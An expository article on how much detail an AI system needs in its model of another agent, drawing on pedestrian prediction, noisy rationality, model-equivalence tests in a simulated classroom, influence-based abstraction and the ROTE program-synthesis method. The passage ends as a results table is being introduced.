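# How detailed an AI system's model of another agent must be to predict it well

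## What it means to model another agent, and what detail costs

An AI system that acts among people or other machines has to predict what they will do before it can decide what to do itself, as a driver or negotiator does. Whatever it uses to make the prediction is its *agent model*, which can be anything from a single average to a simulation of how one person reasons. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) sorts the existing methods into seven families.

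Game theorists, psychologists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have all built models of other agents, and they have repeatedly had to decide how much detail to include. A more detailed model can capture things that a simpler one misses, but it needs more data to fit and more time to run, and much of the added detail may never change a decision.

### Will this pedestrian step out?

A car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb, with no traffic light. The driver, or the software driving the car, must predict whether she will step out.

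The crudest model is a base rate. If 3 in 100 people at a given type of kerb step in front of a car, the model assigns everyone there a probability of 0.03. A model of routines adds regular patterns of behaviour without explaining why they occur. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020), a review for designers of automated vehicles, gives the example of commuters who cross the road in the same way every day and then check their phones. A system that recognises the start of such a sequence can predict the rest.

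A goal-based model assigns the pedestrian a goal, such as reaching the bus stop opposite, and predicts how she would walk there. This works well when her start and destination are both known. Usually the destination is unknown, so the model has to average over guesses about it.

Beliefs make the pedestrian harder to model, because she acts on where she thinks the car is. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated pedestrian that perceives only some of the nearby vehicles, judges their distance with random error, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and starts to move about 0.35 seconds after deciding. It learned by trial and error from a reward that balances safety, progress, waiting and effort. After training, it reproduced several documented habits of real pedestrians that had not been programmed in, such as accepting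 shorter gaps in traffic after a long wait.

A further model includes what the pedestrian thinks the driver will do. If she reads a slowing car as a yielding car, she may step out before it stops, so the driver's own braking helps cause the event the driver is trying to predict. Clothing can also affect her behavior by changing what she expects drivers to do. Drivers yield more readily to people in high-visibility jackets, and Camara and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian who knows this may cross more boldly when she wears one.

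Finally, the system can have a profile of this particular pedestrian that includes her age, whether she is looking at a phone, and how she crossed yesterday. Older people, for instance, walk more slowly and wait for larger gaps in traffic.

*Fidelity* is how much of the other agent's real structure and individual detail a model keeps. The pedestrian models show that it can increase in three ways. A model can include more internal structure, such as goals, beliefs, and the limits of eyesight and reaction time. It can include more recursion, meaning models of models, as when the driver predicts what the pedestrian predicts about the driver. It can also include more detail about the particular individual. A model can have a lot of one of these and none of the others. For example, a shop's record of everything one customer has bought is rich in individual detail but contains no internal structure.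 The rational consumer in an economics textbook has goals and beliefs but doesn't represent any particular person.

Nobody models another agent in complete detail. As Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) observe in *Machine Theory of Mind*, people predict strangers rather well without estimating the activity of their neurons. But adding one kind of detail can help little if another is missing. In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested which assumptions a model needs to produce five known behaviours of drivers and pedestrians. Their base model looked half a second ahead and produced two of the five. They then added *theory of mind*, which means predicting an agent by attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to it. Some versions reproduced a pedestrian's hesitation in front of a car that does not yield.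 None produced the driver who brakes harder than necessary to invite a pedestrian across, or the one who speeds up to claim priority, until the researchers combined theory of mind with a longer view of future rewards. Representing the pedestrian's intentions doesn't help a driver model that looks only half a second ahead, because the benefit of influencing those intentions comes later.

### From what an agent values to what it does

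A goal predicts nothing until the model has a rule that leads from value to action. The simplest rule is that the agent always takes its best option, and it breaks down at the first mistake, to which it had given probability zero. The usual repair is *noisy rationality*: the assumption that an agent usually, but not always, picks the option it values more. In the common form, which *Expectation Alignment* (2024) sets out, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(beta times its value):

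$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a')}}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the agent, the sum runs over all its options, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses higher-value options. Suppose waiting is worth 1 more to the pedestrian than stepping out. At $\beta = 0$ she steps out half the time, at $\beta = 1$ 27% of the time, and at $\beta = 3$ a little under 5%. As $\beta$ grows further, the probability of this mistake approaches zero. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard model of human decision-making. Methods that learn what people want from their feedback typically use one fixed $\beta$ for all the feedback, so they include very little detail about individuals.

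The formula is known to handle similar options poorly, a problem that *LESS is More* (2020) addresses for movement through space. If crossing and waiting have equal value, each gets probability 1/2. If the modeller lists crossing twice, once straight and once slightly diagonally, the probability of crossing rises to 2/3, even though nothing about the pedestrian has changed.

### Accuracy, and what it is worth

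*Predictive accuracy* is how closely a model's predictions match what the agent then does. A model can have high accuracy or high fidelity without the other. A model that records only the commuter's routine represents nothing about her mind, yet it may be right nearly every morning. A detailed simulation of her reasoning will be wrong if it starts from a bad estimate of how fast she thinks the car is going.

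Raw accuracy is also hard to read without knowing what was achievable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, note that 55% would be a striking success for the direction of a share price and very poor for the motion of the Earth. They propose a measure called completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

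By this measure, a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, while the best model tested of how people make up random sequences was 24% complete. In the lottery case, a better theory using the same inputs would bring almost no improvement in prediction, so any large improvement would have to come from new information about the person or the choice.

People are harder to predict for a further reason, which is that they do not repeat themselves exactly. The *test-retest ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach given that inconsistency. Researchers estimate it by asking the same people the same questions twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this two weeks apart in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* and found 79.5% agreement on survey items.

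A predictor can be right more often than people give the same answer in two rounds of questions. Suppose someone answers yes with probability 0.8 each time she hears a question, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a predictor that always guesses yes is right 80% of the time. Retests also pick up real changes of opinion, so *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats the human agreement rate as a lower bound on reliability. A predictor that only matches that rate may therefore still have room to improve.

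*Decision value* is how much better the modelling system's own choices turn out because it uses the model. Suppose that, in the driver example, braking carries a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 20. Suppose also that braking always prevents the collision and that a pedestrian who steps out in front of an unbraked car is always hit. If she steps out with probability $p$, driving on has an expected loss of $20p$, so the driver should brake when $p$ is above 0.05.

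Now compare two errors. A model that gives 0.3 when the truth is 0.6 is badly wrong, and the error is free, since the driver brakes in either case. A model that gives 0.03 when the truth is 0.07 is off by only 0.04, but the driver carries on at an expected cost of 1.4 instead of paying 1. The reverse mistake loses the same 0.4, because the driver pays 1 to avoid an expected cost of 0.6. (A collision that costs only twenty brakings is absurdly cheap, and the numbers are there for the arithmetic. At a cost of 20,000 the threshold drops to 0.00005, and the errors that matter are errors about very rare events.)

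Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) measured the same effect in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small artificial world where a planner must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of their predictive models made errors only about irrelevant things, such as a colour and a drifting object. Another made most of its errors about the position of the planner or the key. Their total errors differed by only 1%, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the first model and 37% with the second. These were models of an environment, not of another agent, but a total error combines relevant and irrelevant errors in the same way for both.

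Better prediction can even accompany worse decisions. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, cite a 2014 study of automated tutoring in which a model's fit to unseen learner data improved while the teaching policy chosen using it earned less reward. Evidence on this point is limited. Of the 106 evaluations they classified, 40 measured only whether the system achieved its objective. Just 2 compared an explicit forecast with a real person's response to an action that the system or the experimenter chose.

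### How detail can make predictions worse

Irrelevant detail sounds harmless, something to include in case it helps. With limited data it does damage.

Suppose an agent takes some action, such as accepting an offer, with probability 0.4 in five kinds of situation and 0.6 in five others. An observer who does not know these probabilities has $n$ observations spread evenly over the ten kinds of situation. The observer could use a simple model that pools all the observations to estimate a single rate, or a detailed model that estimates a separate rate for each kind of situation.

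The pooled estimate settles around 0.5, so it is always off by about 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its expected squared error. Chance variation in the sample adds 0.24/$n$, where 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6, the variance of a single observation. The ten separate rates have no built-in error, but each is estimated from only $n$/10 observations, so the chance variation is ten times as large, 2.4/$n$. An observer who knew which situations belong together could use a third model with two rates, each estimated from half the data, and its error would be 0.48/$n$.

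| Observations | One pooled rate | Ten separate rates | Two correctly grouped rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.0124 | 0.024 | 0.0048 |
| 216 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0024 | 0.0005 |

With 20 observations, the model with ten separate rates has more than five times the error of the model with a single pooled rate, even though only the ten-rate model is true. It becomes the more accurate of the two only above 216 observations. The model with two grouped rates becomes more accurate than the single-rate model at 24 observations, and is more accurate than the ten-rate model at every sample size. This kind of grouping is called *abstraction*, which means treating different agents, mental states or situations as the same to simplify a model. Its benefit here depends entirely on knowing the right groups, and most of the disagreement about agent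 models is over where that knowledge should come from.

A more detailed model also takes more computing time. A model that conditions on the last $k$ observations, each with $m$ possible values, may have to store $m^k$ distributions, or a million for six observations with ten possible values each. In driving, the delay itself does harm. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight predictors of other road users inside a driving simulator and scored the resulting driving for safety, efficiency and comfort. The simplest predictor, which assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity, takes a thousandth of a second. It scored 0.753 with the more capable of two planners when the simulation ran in real time. LaneGCN, a neural network that also uses the map and the interactions between vehicles, takes 24 times as long and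 scored 0.637 under the same conditions.

When the researchers slowed the simulated world to a thirtieth of real time, LaneGCN's score rose to 0.742, while the constant-velocity rule's score hardly changed, at 0.761. Delay evidently accounted for most of the network's disadvantage. Even so, a rule that assumes constant acceleration scored highest in the slowed world, at 0.779.

### When the other agent is predicting too

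The braking example took the pedestrian's probability as fixed. An agent's *best response* is the action that does best given a prediction of what the others will do. The driver's best response was to brake if the probability was above 0.05 and otherwise drive on. But the pedestrian also makes predictions and has her own best responses to them.

If the pedestrian faces the same losses as the driver, each loses 1 by yielding, 20 in a collision, and nothing by going while the other yields. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing strategy alone. This game has three. In one the driver yields and the pedestrian goes, in another the roles are reversed, and in the third each goes with probability 0.05. At that rate, going carries an average loss of 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as yielding, so neither has a reason to change. The driver can therefore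 use equilibrium to make a prediction from the payoffs alone, with no record of anyone's behaviour, but can't use it to determine which of the three equilibria this pedestrian has in mind.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a version of this game, spread over many small decisions to go fast or slow, with 27 people who each crossed 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle. The equilibrium model closely matched how yielding became more likely as the pedestrian and vehicle drew nearer. For this fit, Soni and Fox had to treat a collision as only as bad for the pedestrian as losing 3 seconds. They find this value surprisingly small and link it to the safety rules (the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second with a human ready to cut the power) and to people's dislike of having a vehicle come close. The good fit in that room gives little reason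 to use the same value on a street.

This hazard is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was fitted on and those it is used in. A modelling system can cause it by its own behaviour. If an automated car always yields, pedestrians learn that they can walk in front of it, and the old base rate of 3 in 100 no longer holds. Tran and colleagues found a related effect in their simulator. A predictor's accuracy on recorded traffic was not significantly related to how well the car drove with it, mainly because recorded road users cannot react to the car. Accuracy was related to driving performance when it was measured while the car was driving and the others were reacting.

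Given these trade-offs, there are four competing views of how much detail to keep. The first is that a model needs only the distinctions that would change the modeller's own decision. The second is that people's routines predict their behaviour better than their beliefs and desires do. The third is that predicting behaviour in new situations requires inferring beliefs and goals. The fourth is that a system can learn whatever structure matters from large records of behaviour, without anyone building it in by hand.

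## The view that a model needs only the distinctions that change your own decision

Pynadath and Marsella (2007) argue in *Minimal Mental Models* that the right amount of detail in a model of another agent depends on the modeller's own choices and interests. In their example, a teacher who wants to keep order in her classroom needs to know which pupils dislike each other. If she is also planning a picnic, it helps to know who prefers pizza to hamburgers. Keeping track of their taste in music would be more work for almost no gain. Before this paper, designers had usually decided which goals, plans and features to represent by looking only at the agent they wanted to model. That can produce a model with more detail than the modeller can use, or one that lacks a distinction the modeller needs for its next decision.

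The core of the argument is hard to dispute. If a modeller would act the same way whichever of two models is true, finding out which is true can't improve its actions and wastes effort. Two modellers who face different decisions may therefore need different models of the same person. For example, a bully needs to predict a teacher's punishments, while a better-behaved pupil benefits more from predicting her lessons.

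Fitting the most accurate model first and simplifying it later can miss a model that is perfect for the decision. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) studies the models that a learning system builds of its environment in order to plan. It proves that when the system can represent only a restricted class of models, the one that best fits the data may give wrong values for the plans under consideration, even when another model in the class would give the right values for all of them.

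### Three tests for merging two models

Pynadath and Marsella turn the argument into a procedure. Their model of an agent consists of its beliefs, its available actions and a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Solving the model gives a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation. The modeller starts with an empty set and goes through a list of candidate models one at a time, adding each to the set unless a model already there can replace it. The three tests use different criteria for whether one model can replace another.

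*Behaviour equivalence* merges two models if they give the other agent the same policy. The modeller usually cannot see that agent's reasoning and is affected only by what the agent does, so the reasons behind identical behaviour make no difference to it. But a teacher, for example, may prefer that her pupils like her rather than fear her, even if they obey her equally either way, and then she has to keep the two models separate.

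*Utility equivalence* measures what a mistake would cost. Suppose $m$ is true. The modeller computes the expected utility of its best response to $m$, and then the expected utility of the response it would have chosen if it had believed $m'$:

$$u_{\text{right}} = EU(\text{best response to } m \mid m \text{ is true})$$
$$u_{\text{wrong}} = EU(\text{best response to } m' \mid m \text{ is true})$$

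It drops $m$ and keeps $m'$ if

$$u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}} \le 0.$$

A modeller can sometimes do better with a wrong model of the other agent than with a correct one. A best response to the truth should normally do at least as well as a best response to an error, but if the other agent also has a wrong model of the modeller, the two mistakes can combine to the modeller's advantage. Pynadath and Marsella expect such gains to disappear as the other agent learns.

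*Approximate utility equivalence* allows a loss of up to a chosen amount $\theta$:

$$u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}} \le \theta.$$

A higher $\theta$ gives fewer models but worse decisions, and the modeller can choose the trade-off by first working out how much each confusion would worsen its decisions.

### The bully and the teacher

Their worked example is a simulated classroom with a bully, his victim, an onlooker and a teacher. The bully decides whether to pick on the victim, and the onlooker then laughs or does nothing. The teacher can respond in seven ways: do nothing, or scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class. A policy for her assigns one of these responses to each of the four combinations of the bully's and onlooker's actions, so there are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies.

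The bully wants to protect his own power, which falls when the teacher punishes him. He also wants the onlooker's approval and wants to reduce the victim's power. His weights on these three aims add up to 1, and different weights make different types of bully, from the attention-seeking to the sadistic. The teacher cares about the power of all three pupils, also with weights that add up to 1. A teacher with a high weight on the victim's power will punish bullying severely, and one with a high weight on the bully's power will let him off. If each weight is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible types of teacher and 66 of bully. With multiples of 0.01, there are 5,151 of each.

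Each type of bully applied the tests to all 66 candidate teachers. Across the 66 × 66 = 4,356 pairings, the teacher chose only 8 of her 2,401 policies. Most of the others make no sense for her given what bullies want, such as punishing the bully for leaving the victim alone and ignoring him when he attacks. Behaviour equivalence left 58 types of bully with five models of the teacher and the other 8 types with four. Utility equivalence reduced the number of models to between two and four.

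How much further the bully can simplify his model of the teacher depends on what he cares about. If he wants only to hurt the victim, he can ignore whether a teacher would punish him, because he doesn't mind being punished. But he still needs to distinguish teachers by whether they would punish the onlooker, because he wants the onlooker to laugh and add to the victim's distress.

The table counts the 66 types of bully by how many models of the teacher each one needs. Losses are percentages of the bully's expected utility.

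| Test | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
| No loss | 0 | 11 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| Loss up to 10% | 7 | 45 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss up to 25% | 16 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss up to 50% | 29 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Seven types can drop to a single model if they accept a loss of 10%, which amounts to not modelling the teacher individually at all. One type still needs four models at a loss of 25%. For 14 types, even a tolerance of 100% does not justify a single model, because acting on the wrong one would leave them with negative utility. The number of models needed for the same teacher therefore ranges from one to four, depending on which type is modelling her.

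The number of models needed is small in large part because the scenario is simple. The bully and the onlooker each have two possible actions, and the bully assumes that the onlooker has the same model of the teacher as he does. A model of the teacher can therefore lead to only four combinations of responses, and utility equivalence never left more than four models. A modeller with more options should expect to need more models.

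The second and third tests have a gap because they compare two models as if the modeller were sure which one was correct. Suppose picking on the victim is worth 4 to the bully and a punishment is worth −10. One possible teacher punishes bullying half the time and another always does. The bully expects −1 from the first and −6 from the second, so with either teacher he does better by doing nothing, which is worth 0. The test therefore merges the two models, and he keeps the one of the teacher who punishes half the time.

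Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the real teacher never punishes or always does. The true chance of punishment is 0.5, so picking on the victim is worth 4 − 5 = −1. But his reduced set has the stand-in in place of a teacher who always punishes, so he calculates a chance of 0.25 and a value of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and goes ahead. The merger was harmless only as long as he knew which group the teacher belonged to. Merging models that predict identical behaviour does not cause this problem, because swapping one for the other leaves the average chance of punishment unchanged.

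### Decisions that unfold over time

In *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Zeng and Doshi (2014) proved this view for a modeller that plans several steps ahead and is unsure which model of the other agent is true. One of their test problems has two agents in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. Each agent can open a door or listen for growls. The candidate models of the other agent differ in where that agent believes the tiger is.

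The other agent also learns, which makes it harder to model. Its beliefs change each time it acts and observes something, so one candidate model turns into several. In the tiger problem, the number of models can grow up to sixfold at every step. Zeng and Doshi therefore keep a *behaviourally minimal set*, which has one representative for each group of models with the same policy. They give each representative the total probability of its group.

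Their proof that this leaves the best plan unchanged works backwards from the last step. There the value of an action to the modeller is an average of its payoffs, weighted by the probability of each model:

$$Q(a) = \sum_m b(m)\, R(a, a_m)$$

Here $b(m)$ is the probability of model $m$, $a_m$ is the action that $m$ predicts, and $R$ is the modeller's payoff. (The full version also averages over where the tiger is.) If two models with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 both predict listening, they contribute $0.2R + 0.3R = 0.5R$, the same as one model with probability 0.5.

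One step earlier, an action's value is its immediate payoff plus the value of the situation that follows. Merging models with the same policy leaves the immediate payoff unchanged, for the reason just given. It also leaves the probability of each observation unchanged, because what the modeller sees next depends on what the other agent did and not on why. A policy covers the whole remaining future, so two models with the same policy still match after the other agent has acted and made the same observation. They therefore stay in the same group, and by the last-step argument, merging them doesn't change the value of the situation that follows. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

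Grouping models saves computation, but how much depends on the problem. Planning four steps ahead in the tiger problem took 5.8 seconds without grouping and 0.47 seconds with it. At eight steps, the program ran out of memory without grouping but finished in 10.5 seconds with it. In a simulated pursuit, where a drone hunts a fugitive heading for a safe house, 30 models of the fugitive fell into 16 groups, a much smaller reduction than for the bully.

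Later work moved towards the looser standard. *A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, by Conroy, Zeng and colleagues, groups models by their effect on the modeller's expected reward, which shrinks the set of models further.

### Only the influence matters

A waiter may need to know how long a cook will take to make a dish, but nothing else about how the cook prepares it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) develops this observation into a general method called *influence-based abstraction*. The method keeps only the variables through which the other agent affects the modeller, whereas grouping still represents that agent by a complete policy.

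In their example, a rover on Mars is trying to reach a site, and a satellite can send it a route plan that makes each move more likely to succeed. The rover, as the modeller, first lists the variables that directly affect its own rewards and observations, which are its position and whether it has a plan. It then looks for anything outside the list that directly changes something on it, and finds only the satellite's decision to send a plan. That decision may depend on the satellite's battery, requests from other rovers and much else, but these affect the rover only through the decision.

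Next the modeller works out which part of its own history helps to predict that decision. The rover needs to remember only when the plan arrived, if it has. The *influence* is the probability of each possible outside event $u$ (here, the satellite sending a plan or not) given the relevant local history $D$. The modeller then uses it to fill the gap in its own small model:

$$P(x' \mid x, a, D) = \sum_u P(x' \mid x, a, u)\, I(u \mid D)$$

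In this formula $x$ is the modeller's local situation, $a$ its action and $x'$ the situation that follows. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a best response computed in the small model is also a best response in the full one. The rover's model doesn't need to distinguish a satellite that delays because its battery is low from one that delays because it is busy, if both give the same chance of a plan after every history the rover could have.

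The proof assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed, but a fixed policy can respond to everything the agent has seen and done, so the proof also covers agents that learn as they go. The main obstacle is computing the influence. This generally requires working through the full system, including the battery, and the relevant history can grow with every step.

### What an approximate influence can cost

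The practical alternative is to train a predictor of the influence on simulated data. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, worked out how much the modeller can lose by planning with such a predictor:

$$\text{loss} \le 2h^2\,|R|\,\max_{t,\,D} \lVert I - \hat{I} \rVert_1$$

$h$ is the number of steps, $|R|$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and $\hat{I}$ is the approximate influence. The last term is the total error in the predicted probabilities at the step and history where that total is largest. The loss is zero if this term is zero.

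The guarantee weakens quickly as the plan gets longer. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a reward between −1 and 1, and the predictor's worst error in the probability of a plan arriving is one percentage point. The probability of no plan is then also off by a point, so the error term is 0.02 and the bound on the loss is 2 × 100 × 0.02 = 4. Total reward ranges from −10 to 10, so the loss can never exceed 20. A worst error of five percentage points raises the bound to 20, which makes it uninformative. For a plan of $h$ steps, the bound is uninformative once the error term reaches 1/$h$. With 100 steps, that takes an error of only half a percentage point.

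Two variants bring the bound closer to practice. The first replaces the error term with $\sqrt{2 D_{KL}}$, where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Standard neural network training reduces the average of this divergence, but the bound depends on its maximum. The second variant replaces the unknown true influence with frequencies counted in test data, and holds with high probability. It requires enough samples of every possible history, and a history of just ten yes-or-no signals has 1,024 possible forms.

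Performance in the experiments followed the average error fairly well, though no theorem guarantees this. Congeduti and colleagues trained networks to predict the influence for the rover, for a traffic light in a network of four junctions, and for one of two firefighters protecting a row of houses. In all three, the resulting plans improved as the average error fell, and the rover's plan was close to optimal after about six passes through the training data. In the key-and-door world of Wang, Fan and Huang, by contrast, two models with nearly the same total error led to very different success rates. A plausible reason is that an influence predictor never has to predict the irrelevant details that accounted for much of the total error in the key-and-door world.

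### The price of finding the groups

This approach can look circular because the modeller apparently has to solve two detailed models to learn that they are equivalent. For each candidate teacher, the simulated bully tries all 2,401 policies, works out how he and the onlooker would respond, and picks the one that is best for that teacher. With 66 candidates, he tries about 158,000 policies before merging anything. Zeng and Doshi also acknowledge that exact grouping requires solving every model on the initial list. This computation can still be worthwhile if the modeller, or its designer, sorts the models once and then uses the small set many times.

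Pynadath and Marsella suggest several shortcuts, with different risks. The modeller can compare a new candidate with a random sample of the models it has kept, or only with those whose weights are close to the candidate's. If it misses a match, it keeps a duplicate, which takes extra time but doesn't harm the decision. It can also compare two policies in a random sample of situations. This is riskier, because two teachers may act the same way in every sampled situation but differently in others.

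All of these shortcuts require solving each candidate at least once. Zeng and Doshi avoid this by solving a random handful of models and then only those whose beliefs differ from all of the handful by more than a distance $\epsilon$. They give every other model the solution of its nearest solved neighbour. Over $T$ steps, one such substitution lowers the other agent's payoff by at most $T\epsilon$ times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. This bound doesn't cover the modeller's own loss, which is what matters on this view. Zeng and Doshi say that the effect on the modeller's plan is hard to determine, but in their experiments the modeller's loss became serious only for large $\epsilon$.

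They also tried a coarser grouping, which merges all models that predict the same action at the current step, whatever they predict afterwards. This leaves no more groups than there are actions. In the drone pursuit on a five-by-five grid, with six steps of planning, it cut the computing time from about ten minutes to two, but the drone earned only about 62% as much reward as with the finer groups.

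A grouping method that takes less computation would not fix a bad list of candidates, because all three tests compare models only with one another, not with the real teacher. Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013), in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, gave an agent a single model of its human opponents in a negotiation game about a war. In the model, players knew the odds of winning a battle, which the actual game hid from them. Many of the 240 players behaved differently from the model, and whether this hurt the agent depended on which of two versions of the game they were playing.

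### When a new option splits a group

The bully in the earlier example gains 4 from picking on the victim and loses 10 if he is punished. He is considering two teachers who both punish him whenever he attacks and leave him alone otherwise. One would forgive a pupil who apologised at once, and the other would not. Apologising isn't among his options, so the two teachers have the same policy and pass even the strictest test for merging them. He merges them and does nothing, which gives him a value of 0.

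Then he learns to apologise, which costs him 1 in pride.

| Bully's action | Forgiving teacher | Strict teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | −6 | −6 |
| Attack and apologise | 3 | −7 |

His best action is now to attack and apologise if the teacher is forgiving, and to do nothing if she is strict. He loses 7 if he mistakes a strict teacher for a forgiving one, and 3 if he makes the opposite mistake. He could safely group the two teachers together before, but now he needs to distinguish them, even though neither has changed.

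Approximate groups can depend on the order of the list. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the bully tolerates a loss of 5. If he considers the strict teacher first, he can drop the forgiving one, since treating her as strict loses him only 3. But if he considers the forgiving teacher first, he has to keep both.

New aims can split groups in the same way. When the bully cared only about hurting the victim, he could ignore whether the teacher would punish him, but he has to consider it once he minds being punished.

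Grimm and colleagues generalize this objection. They call two models of an environment equivalent if they agree for a given set of policies and value functions, where a value function assigns each state a number for the future reward expected from it. Adding policies or value functions can only shrink the class of models equivalent to the true one. In an environment with ten states and four actions, a model of what follows each action has 360 free numbers. Requiring it to agree with the true model for every action and five independent value functions leaves at most 200 of them free. With ten such functions, none are free, and only the true model meets the requirement. The result should also apply, at least in outline, to models of other agents, because their policies, once fixed, are part of the modeller's environment. It would mean that a modeller that might have to take any action for any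 purpose can't safely omit any detail.

Few modellers are in that position, and one with a stable job can regroup when its options change. Regrouping requires keeping the detailed models, so the modeller still saves time but no longer saves memory. The bully would also still have to find out which teacher he has. He can't learn this from the record of past lessons, because nobody in that classroom has ever apologised.

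## The view that routines predict behaviour better than beliefs and desires

The simulated bully predicted his teacher's behaviour from what she wanted. He could instead have watched a few lessons and written down a rule, such as "if someone attacks the victim, the teacher punishes the attacker". In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems use such rules to predict people. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows *scripts*, familiar sequences of actions set off by a trigger, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. An observer who knows the crossing script can predict what a pedestrian will do without working out where she is going or what she believes.

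### How much behaviour is scripted?

Ullman and Bass (2024), in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, surveyed 2,962 adults in the United States about their interactions over the past week. On average, respondents estimated that the other person had acted automatically in about 45% of those interactions, though few answers were near that average and they clustered around 30% and 70%. Ullman and Bass stress that these remembered impressions don't establish how often the other person actually acted automatically.

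According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), people with stronger habits are more certain of their intentions, but intentions predict strongly habitual behaviour less well. The suggested reason is that people notice their behaviour but not the cue that triggered it, so they infer a goal afterwards. If this is right, a system that predicts behaviour from people's stated goals could be least accurate when people sound most certain.

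One objection is that even scripted behaviour depends on beliefs and desires. A barista who asks every customer about milk presumably wants to do her job well. Ullman and Bass accept that their data can't rule this out, but they think that anyone who adds the extra mental state must show that it explains something. A predictor needs to consider that desire only if it changes what the barista does next, which it doesn't on an ordinary morning.

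### From a few observed steps to a program

Jha and colleagues call their algorithm ROTE, short for "Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables". It represents an agent as a small computer program with a few internal states, a rule for acting in each state and a rule for moving between states. A guard's program, for instance, might make the guard patrol until it sees an intruder and then chase the intruder.

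A language model first reads a record of what the agent saw and did, and writes 30 short Python programs that could have produced it. The instructions tell it to assume that the agent follows fixed rules, even if the real agent sometimes acts at random. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\lambda \mid h) \propto P(\lambda) \prod_i P(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a program, $h$ is the history, and $a_i$ is the action the agent took after observing $o_i$. The prior $P(\lambda)$ is the probability the language model gave to the program's text when writing it. Each extra word multiplies this probability by a number below 1, so longer programs tend to start with less weight.

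A program with fixed rules would give probability zero to any action it did not predict, so a single slip by the agent would rule the program out. ROTE avoids this with an error term $\epsilon$. The predicted action gets probability $1-\epsilon$, and the other actions share $\epsilon$ equally. Noisy rationality solves the same problem by making mistakes less likely the more value they lose. ROTE has no values to rank mistakes by, so it treats them all as equally likely.

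Suppose an agent on a grid can stay, interact with an object or move in any of four directions. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the predicted action has probability 0.9 and each of the other five has probability 0.02. One candidate program, with a prior of 0.3, patrols by moving right until it hits a wall and then moving left. The other, with a prior of 0.7, fetches a green block three squares to the right.

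The agent moves right three times. Both programs predicted this, so their weights don't change. It is now standing on the block, where the fetching program predicts that it will pick the block up and the patrol program predicts another move to the right. It moves right:

$$P(\text{patrol} \mid h) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 0.95$$

For the next step, the patrol program predicts a move right and the fetching program predicts a move left, back towards the block. The weighted probability of right is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.86, so ROTE predicts a move right. If the agent moves left instead, the weight of the patrol program drops back to 0.3. With $\epsilon = 0$, the weight would drop to zero and stay there, however well the program predicted later moves.

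### The grid, the household and the human players

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE on ten scripted agents in a small grid with walls and coloured blocks. Some patrolled in a line, a loop or an L shape, and others planned routes to particular blocks. After observing 20 steps, ROTE had to predict the next ten. The researchers then recruited ten people to act out the same scripts as they understood them, without seeing the code. The last test used a household simulator in which agents controlled by language models did chores such as cleaning up toys, and ROTE had to predict which of 19 types of action came next.

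ROTE beat three other methods in every setting. These were behaviour cloning (a neural network trained to copy recorded actions), a language model asked directly for the next action, and *AutoToM*, which proposes a model of the agent's mind and then works backwards from actions to goals and beliefs (inverse planning). The table gives the best accuracy of each prompted method across three fairly small language models and, for ROTE, across four versions of the algorithm. The last column is one divided by the number of possible actions.

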